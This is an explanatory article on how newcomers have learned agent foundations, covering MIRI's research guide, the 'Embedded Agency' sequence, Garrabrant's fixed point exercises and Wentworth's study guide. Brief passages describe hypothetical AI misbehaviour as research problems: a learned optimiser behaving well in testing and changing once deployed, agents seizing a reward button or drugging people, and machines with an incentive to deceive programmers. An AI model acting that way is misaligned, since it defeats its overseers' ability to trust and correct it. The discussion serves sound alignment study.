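# Agent foundations in alignment study guides and courses since 2019

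## What agent foundations is and how MIRI introduced newcomers to it

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how agents reason, decide and hold goals. It draws on mathematics, philosophy and computer science. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about what it prefers, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The field developed within AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In much other alignment research, people run experiments on existing trained models, for example to interpret their internal workings or to train them with human feedback. Researchers in agent foundations ask what a trustworthy agent would be in principle, regardless of how it is built.

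Until 2019, newcomers learned agent foundations mainly from a reading list on MIRI's website. Since then, forum authors, independent researchers and course organisers have written their own introductions, and some organisers have decided that beginners don't need the subject. These groups disagree about what newcomers should learn, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some knowledge of the field's problems and MIRI's list.

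### The agent outside its world

The textbook account of a rational agent rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that any agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Such an agent goes through its available actions, works out for each action *a* how probable each outcome *o* would be, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

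EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, is about the fullest version of this account. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the model assumes the agent is outside its environment, interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels, and is larger than the environment. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the computable environments it considers contains AIXI.

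A real machine, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about, is made of the same kind of parts, and is smaller than that world. Researchers call such a machine an embedded agent. A small puzzle called the five-and-ten problem shows why the textbook account fails for it.

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. But if it knows its own program well enough to predict that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. To compare the options, it still needs the expected utility of taking the five, which requires a probability conditional on that zero-probability event. The usual formula, P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), then gives 0/0, so the agent cannot calculate the expected utility of taking the five.

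Replacing probabilities with proofs makes matters worse. In this version, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. If the search runs out, it takes the ten. One such statement, S, is "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If there were a proof of S, the agent would find it, take the five and get $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half would also be true, because the agent didn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this by studying its own program. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S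 exists, and an agent with enough time to search finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and more thinking does not fix it. They admit to cheating slightly, since they wrote the agent to take the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. With a more even-handed rule, the result depends on the order in which the agent searches. This weakens the example as a case against proof-based agents in general, but the underlying difficulty remains. Using the textbook formula requires knowing what *would* happen if the agent acted otherwise, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of that "would" for a machine that can read its own program.

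### MIRI's technical agenda

MIRI had already listed such problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The paper groups six research topics under three challenges in building a machine smarter than people: making it reliably pursue the goals it has, giving it good goals, and making it cooperate while its programmers fix their mistakes.

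- Realistic world-models: how can an agent learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains it?
- Decision theory: which available action is best, given that the agent will in fact take only one of them?
- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner treat facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to work out?
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail?
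- Error-tolerant design: what kind of agent would let its programmers correct it or switch it off, without any incentive to stop them?
- Value specification: how can a machine learn human values that nobody is able to write out in full?

The topics depend on one another. A reasoner may know exactly what complicated mechanism is inside a closed box, yet be unable to say which of two chutes it will drop a ball into, because tracing every lever takes too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, called logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. An agent that models a world containing itself always has this uncertainty, so progress on world-models requires progress on logical uncertainty first.

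Decision theory has a similar dependence. Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their example, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, so it recommends defection, even though the two programs are bound to choose alike. They thought the case was practical as well as curious, because real agents will deal with others who predict them fairly well. They left open what counts as a copy if the other program is in a different language or matches the agent only 98 per cent of the time.

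They chose the six topics by four tests. A problem had to allow immediate progress, lie outside the areas where many researchers were already working, bear on aligned systems in particular, and be unsafe to delegate to AI systems. The last test rules out many problems, including computer vision, because a machine with an incentive to deceive its programmers could still do sound work on them. That machine should not be asked to design the method for removing the incentive. On the third test, they conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI theory, and that answers might help anyone build intelligent systems.

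Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to argue for doing theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play it in the ideal case, by searching the tree of possible moves. Nobody could run the full search, but programmers now knew what their practical methods were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same for intelligence. They granted that practice has often come before theory in other fields, but claimed that the order matters when mistakes can kill people. The analogy depends on intelligence having an ideal description as tidy as that of chess. They hoped to find one but could not yet show that it existed.

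The name "agent foundations" originally covered all six topics. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, some people later used it for only the first four, which the agenda groups as "highly reliable agent designs", because MIRI did most of its work there. People also disagree about what kind of inquiry it is. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, likened it to the theory of computation, much of which was worked out without experiments. He struggled to see how an experiment would bear on his own work, because the powerful agents he studies do not exist yet. A commenter replied that humans and current AI models are both available to study, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about anything stronger.

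### The research guide

MIRI had a reading list for people who wanted to work on these problems. MIRI (2014) announced it on 6 November of that year as the successor to Louie Helm's list of recommended courses, and promised regular updates as new lines of research opened. Soares wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research* for students who hoped to join MIRI and wondered what to study, and for professionals from other fields who wanted to catch up. He sent experienced mathematicians straight to the technical agenda, and did not set out to justify the importance of the problems.

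The guide starts with set theory, computability and logic, and probability, followed by some statistics, machine learning and general AI. For several of these subjects, Soares gives chapter numbers so that readers don't have to finish the book. The guide then covers the research topics in nearly the same order as the agenda, with a short sketch of each problem and a numbered list of papers. Where a topic needs more background, the guide adds textbooks. It puts game theory and provability logic (the logic of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs) before the decision theory papers, and first-order logic before the papers on Vingean reflection. It ends with optional mathematics, including category theory and topology, and a few books on the reasons for doing this work.

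Each sketch poses a small research problem. In the one on realistic world-models, Soares asks the reader to imagine a program, called the universe, with one function missing. The reader must supply an agent as that function, and is scored on how well the agent learns what the universe program is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction describes ideal prediction for an observer outside the program, but Soares points out that "learning the universe program" has no clear meaning for an agent inside it. In a second sketch, the reader must work out how much diamond there is in a world described only as a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. An agent that values diamonds and recognises them by their carbon atoms may lose track of what it values once it adopts a physics of protons and neutrons instead of atoms.

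The lists vary widely in length. The one for Vingean reflection has four main papers, followed by technical reports. Soares warns that most of these reports explain their motivation badly. For corrigibility, MIRI's word for an agent's willingness to accept correction, he says a paper or two will bring the reader up to date.

Soares did not mean anyone to read it all in order. He advised readers to learn the basics, then pick one topic and study it in depth, and not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". They could then move into research in two ways. One was to attend a MIRI workshop and get to know the staff, though places were few and workshops infrequent. The other was to solve an open problem from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and post the result there, which Soares called the fastest way to start contributing. This was difficult for a student working alone, because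 the forum's posts were often, as he acknowledged, opaque to outsiders.

### How the list went out of date

MIRI did not keep up the regular updates. In a forum post headed *Question*, a reader who wanted current material on corrigibility asked whether MIRI had stopped maintaining its list. A respondent from MIRI's side listed every major change since mid-2015: two textbooks replaced with others, four works added and one anthology dropped. The additions were two textbooks on statistics and machine learning, MIRI's separate agenda for machine learning systems, and a book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on how institutions go wrong. None was a new result in agent foundations. The respondent conceded that a lot of new material was missing and put a notice at the top of the guide.

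That notice, dated March 2019, addressed two audiences. MIRI invited programmers to attend its workshops on AI risk and to apply for engineering jobs, which didn't require familiarity with its research. It directed people who wanted to understand the research to "Embedded Agency" and a general field guide on getting started, and those who wanted problems to solve to a set of exercises on fixed point theorems. They could consult the old textbook list afterwards. Soares's second route had also changed, because the AI Alignment Forum, which EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates to October 2018, had replaced the forum where he had told newcomers to look for open problems.

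In June 2022 MIRI added another notice above the first, repeating that the guide "has only been lightly updated since 2015" and saying that it was "also currently doing less hiring (though not zero hiring)". The workshops that MIRI had recommended in 2019 were not running. MIRI now directed questions about getting involved to Buck Shlegeris at another organisation, Redwood Research, or to LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this community writes.

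In *Question especially for MIRI folks*, a LessWrong user asked the staff whether the guide was still sufficient for contributing to newer work by researchers around MIRI. The user wrote that the list had hardly changed in years, while these researchers had produced Cartesian frames (a formal treatment of the boundary between agent and environment), finite factored sets (an approach to time and causation) and infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world), and Stuart Armstrong had done a lot of work as well.

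Scott Garrabrant, co-author of "Embedded Agency", answered that nobody had really updated the list since before he joined in 2015, and that he had read basically none of the books on it. He then reconstructed the thinking behind it. In his account, someone who wants a philosophically solid understanding of anything, built up from its parts, should probably start with mathematics. People in a field that has not yet settled on its basic concepts should study broadly and focus on foundations, and those studying how minds work should give a little extra attention to reasoning, optimisation and algorithms. He said the titles were just MIRI's best guess at the best textbook on each subject.

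He stood by the reasoning, but only for people who already had that goal and would keep it if MIRI switched to global poverty. He said that anyone planning to spend two years on the mathematics and then ask for a job should talk to someone at MIRI first. He rejected studying in order to serve MIRI's research directions, and told readers to "ask what agent foundations can do for you". He defended the list well as general education, but came close to conceding the user's point, because he did not explain how to get from the textbooks to finite factored sets or anything else on the user's list. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, answered the same question with a reading list for her own research program: textbooks on computational complexity, probability and machine learning, and a survey of bandit problems, in which a learner must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.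 Newcomers now had at least two syllabuses, and had to know whose research they wanted to join before choosing one.

Meanwhile, MIRI's leaders were losing faith in the research the guide recruited people to do. According to a footnote that a reader quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

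Neglect is only part of the problem, because agent foundations is also hard to arrange into a syllabus. In *About this wiki*, Altair says he presents the agenda of his research group, Dovetail, as a web of linked pages because the field is interdisciplinary and has no settled framework, which makes it hard to present in a linear order. A student who arrived in the summer of 2022 still needed an order in which to read the newer work, and people to discuss it with. MIRI's page offered a textbook list from 2015, links to a few general guides and conversations, and the name of someone to write to.

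## Learning from the research posts: Alignment Forum sequences and exercises

The people who built the AI Alignment Forum instead planned for newcomers to read the research itself, in order, and work through it. When they launched the forum in 2018, they promised a better introduction to the field than anyone then offered. They also announced three new sequences (ordered series of posts that each make up one work), with daily posts for the next six to eight weeks. One of the three was "Embedded Agency", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant.

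Learning from the research posts suits a field with few settled results. Textbooks cover the background, but the open problems are in the posts, so anyone who wants to work on those problems eventually has to read the posts. Whether a beginner should start with them depends on how readable they are.

### The four parts of "Embedded Agency"

Demski and Garrabrant begin with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and, like the idealised learner AIXI, acts on his world from outside. Emmy is an embedded agent, inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand Alexei, thanks to AIXI, and want to understand Emmy equally well. They split that problem into four parts.

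The part on decision theory starts with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can read its own program ends up taking a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill. One repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. This fails in an example where an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it and may see no point in punishing a one-off. The agent would learn from such experiments that stealing pays, even though the interviewer would not hire it if its program showed a policy of stealing.

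A card game adds a further difficulty. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief. If Alice shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, Alice should therefore commit to hiding her card, even though showing a low card looks better once she has drawn it.

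Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, gets this right by having an agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. But the earlier self must foresee every situation that could arise, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do. A student who accepts this answer therefore needs a theory of how such an agent should model its world.

That is the subject of the second part, embedded world-models. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its trust towards those that predict well. Most guarantees about this method assume that the set contains the truth, a condition called realizability. Without it, the reasoner may never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, when the coin is in fact fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis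 and each tail halves them. Over a long run the odds swing back and forth without limit, so the reasoner keeps switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

The reasoner still has one guarantee, which covers its predictions but not its actions. If it gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/8, its predictions can never score more than log₂ 8, or three bits, worse than that hypothesis, however long the run. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

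An agent inside its world also has a problem that more memory would not solve, because its model of the world can change the world. In one example, someone draws a map of an unfinished road for a construction crew that will read the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be accurate. Game theorists escape similar traps by having players randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player picks each move a third of the time. This solution describes the players' world but doesn't explain how they could have learned what it is like.

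Mathematics raises the same difficulty. No computable assignment of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory. If a reasoner simply updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others published in 2016, is an early attempt at a better method. It still leaves the student without a full replacement for Bayesian updating in a reasoner that cannot hold even one complete hypothesis about its world.

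Robust delegation, the third part, is about handing a task to something smarter. The successor might be a machine that a person builds, or the agent itself a few years later. For an embedded agent the two cases are much alike, since its future self is another part of the environment. The agent has to trust the successor without being able to predict what it will do. If it trusts the successor because it trusts its own reasoning, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. If it trusts the successor without a reason, it may put a task off forever, always confident that it will do the task later.

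The agent must also tell the successor what to aim for. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens:

- Regressional: someone picks basketball players by height, which goes with ability only imperfectly, and the chosen team disappoints.
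- Extremal: strong selection leads to unusual cases in which the old correlation no longer holds.
- Causal: someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

Quantilization is a partial defence that limits how hard an agent optimises. Suppose its designers trust some range of ordinary actions, in which the measure is wrong by at most *c* on average. The agent ranks those actions by the measure, keeps the best fraction *f* and picks one of them at random. In the worst case, all the error is in the fraction it kept, so the agent overestimates the value of its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. With *c* = 0.01, keeping the top tenth allows an expected overestimate of 0.1, and keeping the top hundredth allows one of 1. The designers still have to find a range of actions they can trust, and the calculation doesn't help with that.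 The agent also has no particular reason to build the same limit into its successors.

Learning a goal from people can give an agent an incentive to tamper with whatever defines that goal. If the goal is to have a reward button pressed, the agent has an incentive to seize the button. An agent meant to satisfy human preferences might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug. Nobody knows how to make a capable agent pursue human values without creating this kind of incentive.

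The last part, subsystem alignment, covers threats from inside the agent. For example, someone who wants a house does not want a subsystem that cares only about stairs. Designers can avoid this in the parts they write themselves. But people often solve hard problems by searching a huge space of programs for one that performs well, and that program may itself be an optimiser with its own aim. It could behave well during testing in order to survive, then change once it was in use.

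A toy problem in the posts shows the limits of testing. A safe program prints 1 forever, and printing a single 0 is a catastrophe. As the permitted program length increases, the longest time a faulty program can print 1 before its first 0 grows faster than any computable function. An observer who cannot read the code therefore cannot in practice be certain that a program is safe by watching it run. The student still has not learned, however, how to solve an unfamiliar problem without some kind of search.

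Demski and Garrabrant liken this work to science and most other alignment research to engineering, because they start from what confuses them and not from what a particular system needs. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts, but they do not predict that future machines will fail by being "bad at counterfactuals". They also say they have left out the long arguments over whether AI safety depends on these insights. "Embedded Agency" is therefore an unusual first text, because it gives readers hard puzzles and several partial solutions, but they need another source to explain why the puzzles are worth studying.

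### The fixed point exercises

The sequence also gives readers little practice, but *Fixed Point Exercises* (Garrabrant, 2018) provides some. When people asked Garrabrant what mathematics to study for agent foundations, he suggested either taking the introductory class in every subfield, since he had found later classes much less helpful, or learning enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. He considered these nearly the same advice because fixed point theorems turn up all over mathematics.

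The sequence *Fixed Points* has about 30 exercises, followed by a discussion and four examples of research. A fixed point of a function *f* is an input *x* that the function leaves unchanged, so *f*(*x*) = *x*. Garrabrant wrote the exercises with Sam Eisenstat in three sets, on topology, diagonalization and iteration, which readers can do in any order. The mathematics goes little further than a first course in each subject. Garrabrant said the exercises had no direct connection to AI safety but were useful preparation for agent foundations research.

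The opening exercise is about a path, a row of points joined by edges. Each point is blue or green, with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green. The student must show that an odd number of edges join points of different colours. From left to right, the colour changes only at these edges. An even number of changes would end on blue, but the path ends on green, so the number of such edges is odd and there must be at least one.

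This small fact is enough to locate a fixed point. Take *f*(*x*) = cos *x* on the interval from 0 to 1, with angles in radians, and mark off the interval in tenths. Colour a point blue if cos *x* is greater than *x*, and green otherwise. The left end is blue, because cos 0 = 1. The right end is green, because cos 1 is about 0.54. Somewhere between them the colour must change:

| *x* | cos *x* | Colour |
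|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.825 | blue |
| 0.7 | 0.765 | blue |
| 0.8 | 0.697 | green |
| 0.9 | 0.622 | green |

The cosine of *x* is greater than *x* at 0.7 and less than *x* at 0.8. Cosine is continuous, so it must equal *x* somewhere in between. A grid of hundredths places this fixed point between 0.73 and 0.74, and finer grids locate it more precisely, near 0.739.

In the next two exercises, the student proves that every continuous function from this interval to itself leaves some number unchanged, and explains why this can fail if the endpoints are missing. Halving, for example, leaves only 0 unchanged, and 0 is then no longer in the interval. Later exercises replace the path with a triangle cut into small triangles and coloured with three colours, and end with theorems that economists use to prove that markets have equilibrium prices.

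These theorems are relevant to any agent that predicts itself. Suppose an agent forecasts that it will take the train with probability *p*, reads the forecast, and then takes the train with probability *f*(*p*). The forecast is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so an accurate self-prediction is a fixed point of *f*. If *f*(*p*) = cos(*p*), the only accurate forecast is about 0.739.

A contrary agent catches the train if *p*, its forecast probability of doing so, is below one half, and stays at home otherwise. The actual probability, *f*(*p*), jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals *p*, so every forecast the agent makes is wrong. If the agent may randomise when *p* is exactly one half, an accurate forecast exists again, because it can forecast one half and then toss a coin. Kakutani's theorem extends this result to many dimensions. In *Fixed Point Discussion*, Garrabrant notes that MIRI researchers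 used the theorem to construct reflective oracles, which let idealised agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves.

One of the exercises also shows a weakness of the approach. It asks the student to find a family of functions that changes smoothly even though no choice of fixed points does. One example is the function that adds ½ − *t* to its input and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Its only fixed point is 1 when *t* is slightly below ½, and 0 when *t* is slightly above ½. An agent that responded to its own forecasts like this would go from certainly acting to certainly not acting after a tiny change in *t*. *Fixed Point Discussion* similarly warns that equilibria exist in game theory, but there may be several, they are hard to compute, and the theorem doesn't select one.

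The diagonalization set instead feeds a function its own code. Given any function *f*, we can build a function *g* that takes a piece of code *x*, runs *x* on itself, and applies *f* to the result, so that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*(*x*)). Giving *g* its own code yields *g*(*g*) = *f*(*g*(*g*)), so *g*(*g*) is a fixed point of *f*. Mathematicians use this construction to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, the result behind the five-and-ten problem. Programmers use it to write quines, programs that print their own source code. Garrabrant sees quines as a basic reason to think that the idea of an agent reasoning about itself makes sense.

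In the iteration set, students find a fixed point by applying a function repeatedly. With the cosine, starting from 0.5, the first few results are roughly 0.878, 0.639, 0.803 and 0.695, and the sequence approaches 0.739 from alternate sides. By Banach's theorem, a function that brings every pair of points closer together by at least some constant factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads to it from any starting point. Someone who has done all three sets knows cases where a consistent self-prediction is certain to exist, where there may be several, and where an agent could find one by repeated correction.

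### What later sequences added

After 2019, researchers wrote sequences on separate parts of the problem, usually with heavier mathematics. Garrabrant's "Cartesian Frames" is about the boundary between an agent and its environment. A Cartesian frame is like a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell holds the world that results. If the rows are carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home, and the columns are rain and sunshine, the table has four worlds. Alexei's game determines his table, but Emmy's world can be divided into rows and columns in many ways, depending on whether "the agent" is one person, her hand or her whole team. Garrabrant compared these divisions using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. Readers need to know sets and functions to follow the definitions, and some category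 theory to follow the rest.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a forum author called Diffractor developed, addresses the coin problem, in which every hypothesis is false. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 points in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 points in sunshine and 0 in rain. At a 60 per cent chance of rain, leaving it at home is worth only 4 points on average, so the agent takes the umbrella. The full theory requires measure theory and some functional analysis, both well past the introductory classes that Garrabrant recommended. *Self-study*, an online directory of AI safety reading, describes Kosoy's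 reading list for the wider research program as "math-heavy".

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote about abstraction. No one can track every molecule in a gas, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters to them from its temperature and pressure. In Wentworth's account, a good abstraction *f*(*X*) of a detailed system *X* keeps the information relevant to distant things *Y* and discards the rest, so that P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)). His posts require probability theory, including networks of dependent variables. The Alignment Forum's page on agent foundations lists abstraction and infra-Bayesianism as possible answers to the question in "Embedded Agency" of how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full.

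Adam Shimi's posts on goal-directedness are closer to philosophy and need the least mathematics. He asks what it means for a system to have a goal. The standard account of utility doesn't settle this, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A useful definition has to count a chess program as trying to win without also counting a rock as trying to lie still.

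Each of these sequences uses its own definition of an agent rather than building on the others. An agent is a program in the five-and-ten problem, a set of rows in a Cartesian frame, and a cautious decision-maker that works with sets of probability distributions in infra-Bayesianism. Students who move from one sequence to the next have to work out for themselves how the definitions relate.

### What the Forum recommends now

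The AI Alignment Forum's advice to beginners has hardly changed. In September 2026, its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still recommended four introductory sequences, listing "Embedded Agency" first, followed by Paul Christiano's "Iterated Amplification", Rohin Shah's "Value Learning", and Richard Ngo's "AGI Safety from First Principles". The site's staff suggest that newcomers then write up some of their own thoughts and post them on LessWrong for feedback.

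The AI Alignment Forum's *The Library* offers more choice, with twelve curated sequences as of June 2026. "Embedded Agency", "Infra-Bayesianism" and "Cartesian Frames" are plainly agent foundations, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" covers much of subsystem alignment. The others include two collections of MIRI discussions and a sequence on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. The list omits the sequences by Wentworth and Shimi, as well as the fixed point exercises, which Garrabrant wrote to prepare people for the theory. A student who relies on the list will therefore find the theory more easily than the exercises.

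The AI Alignment Forum also recommends individual posts, but agent foundations is less prominent among them. In early 2026, its *Recommendations* opened with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", Christiano's response to it, and "Simulators", an essay on language models.

### Whether research posts make a good course

One reader who took the beginners' advice literally in late 2021 started learning about alignment research with the illustrated version of "Embedded Agency" because it was at the top of the list. The reader later came to appreciate the work but, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum page, called it "a confusing introduction to alignment". The reader also said it hadn't been obvious that anything beyond the four sequences was important, and suggested linking to the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. Someone else replied that the list had become even more outdated and contained nothing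 on interpretability. A member of the site's team agreed that it needed an update and offered to use a replacement paragraph if anyone sent one, but the four recommendations remained.

One reader's experience is weak evidence, as this reader acknowledged, but there is reason to expect other beginners to have the same trouble. The staff tell contributors that a thought suits the Forum if they would raise it with a colleague in their lab. Colleagues already know the notation and why the problem matters, and they can ask about a skipped step. A beginner reading alone has none of these advantages. Even "Embedded Agency", which was written as an introduction, moves within a few pages from a character playing a video game to a proof using Löb's theorem.

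Defenders of this way of learning can answer that researchers have since made their work easier to follow. Demski expanded "Embedded Agency" in August 2020, explaining in Bensinger and Demski's *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency* that the old version had often gestured at an idea without explaining it fully. Brittany Gelb has written a separate introduction to infra-Bayesianism, "Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism", though it is outside the curated group. Such explanations, which the community calls distillations, help with missing steps and scattered notation, but students still have to decide what to read next.

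The exercises give students a way to find out that they are wrong, which a rewritten explanation cannot do. Garrabrant invited readers to post solutions and questions, with spoiler tags to hide the mathematics from people still working. In the comments on the topology set, one reader conceded that an objection broke their proof and that they did not yet know how to repair it. Another was stuck on the coloured triangle and asked for pointers. This feedback depends on other people doing the same exercises at about the same time. The AI Alignment Forum's *Fixed Point Theorems* page shows 40 comments on the topology set and 13 on the diagonalization set, although diagonalization is closer to the five-and-ten problem.

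Some people who did the exercises also doubted their purpose. One asked for a hint on the higher-dimensional version of the colouring problem, because the geometry needed to solve it seemed far from the mathematics useful for AI risk. Another enjoyed the proofs but was sceptical that they would help with alignment. Garrabrant had never claimed a direct connection. He based his case on his own experience of which mathematics helped him think about agents, and a beginner can't test that until much later.

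Exercises teach the mathematics better than they teach the rest of the subject. A reader can find the hole in a faulty proof about coloured triangles, but no answer key exists for a new account of what an agent "would" have done, so a student who proposes one needs someone who has already seen similar proposals fail. Garrabrant's first suggestion was to work through the exercises with a local MIRIx group, one of the study groups associated with MIRI. Some readers did meet in person to discuss the theory. In Cambridge, the organisers of a discussion series called Engineering Safe AI assigned Demski and Garrabrant's entire sequence as the reading for one session and invited discussion of how important the work was.

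## Learning many fields: John Wentworth's study guide

Readers of the research posts need a lot of background, and John Wentworth, who wrote some of those posts, thought they should gather it from many fields. His *Study Guide* (Wentworth, 2021) is for students who hope to work eventually on technical problems that nobody yet understands, especially agency and alignment. It recommends biology, economics and physics alongside mathematics and programming, and includes almost no alignment research.

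He posted the guide on LessWrong on 6 November and followed it on 19 November with a companion post about becoming an independent researcher. GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of LessWrong, ranks the companion post first among that month's posts, with 356 points from readers, and the guide fifth, with 302.

### Four principles

Wentworth warns that alignment researchers recommend very different preparation, usually whatever they did themselves. His guide largely reflects his own path too. He thinks it suits people who want to do work like his, which is fairly theoretical, very technical, and uses models from many fields to understand agents in the real world.

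Wentworth puts breadth ahead of depth because studying any one topic brings diminishing returns. After a course or two, students know a field's questions and tools and can look up the details later, but they can't look up a tool they have never heard of. He also argues that if a field's own tools were enough to understand a problem, researchers would already understand it, so the missing tools must come from other fields. This argument is weaker because researchers may not have worked on the problem for long enough, and even if the missing tool is in another field, a student doesn't know which one to study.

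Wentworth copes with that uncertainty by practising how to generalize concepts from one field to another. He thinks few courses train this skill, apart from applied mathematics and basic physics. He advises students to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and to try each new tool on one of them. For example, a student whose list includes the behaviour of bacteria could learn control theory and then ask whether a cell steers towards food the way a thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature. Even if the answer is no, the student learns what assumptions the tool depends on.

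Wentworth also wants students to be able to model anything. If they can't say, even in principle, how they would model some system, they should study a field that has good tools for it. Intuitions about a hard problem often come from analogies with other systems, and someone who can model those systems can turn the analogy into mathematics. But he warns against subjects that are presented as extremely general but rarely prove useful, which he says includes a lot of high-level mathematics.

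Wentworth expects most alignment researchers to disagree with his last principle, a high volume of knowledge. He recommends studying a lot because his main ideas about agency came from many places. As a student he read a textbook or watched lectures before a course began, so the class was his second exposure to the material. He thinks skipping prerequisites is often a good idea. He also recommends sitting in on courses, which he says professors love, and he did this for half a dozen courses at universities where he had no affiliation. He restricts this advice to people who are not already struggling with a normal course load.

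### Three tiers of subjects

Wentworth sorts the subjects into three tiers. The technical foundations are roughly what a demanding science university might require of everyone: several programming languages, data structures, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations and multivariate calculus. Studying differential equations took him from being able to model only small parts of the world to being able to model nearly all of it. He supplements these standard subjects with convex optimization, Bayesian probability, microeconomics and practice in writing proofs.

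The middle tier is the "major" in an imaginary degree in alignment and agent foundations. It covers AI, machine learning, algorithms, causality, information theory, game theory, control theory, numerical methods, biology, economics, chaos and statistical mechanics. It also includes E. T. Jaynes's book on probability, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ideas about self-reference, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. The remaining tier has 17 subjects that Wentworth finds useful for hard problems in general but less useful for alignment, including quantum mechanics, circuits, robotics and mathematical finance.

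Wentworth does not expect anyone to finish the whole list. He calls it "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each subject adds to a student's stock of ideas whether or not they finish the rest. He studied most of the subjects because he needed them for problems he cared about.

### What the less expected subjects are for

Convex optimization studies bowl-shaped functions, where going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Linear algebra became a standard course at American universities only in the 1950s and 1960s, and Wentworth expects convex optimization to become one within another fifty years. The course also covers about half of what he wants from multivariate calculus, including how to find the best option under a constraint, which is the method economists use to calculate prices.

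Wentworth includes biology in the major because evolution has produced systems that behave like agents. He recommends Uri Alon's book on biological circuits, which shows that evolved systems share design principles people can understand. When an undergraduate asked how to get a feel for the mathematics of agency, he suggested trying to calculate what an *E. coli* bacterium believes about the world and what it wants from the chemical reactions, concentrations and forces in the cell, which is difficult because no molecule is labeled as a belief or a goal. In the same reply he called "Embedded Agency" the best statement of the field's problems that he knew, although he disagreed with some of its emphasis. *E. coli* was also the first topic in Filan (2022), *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast.

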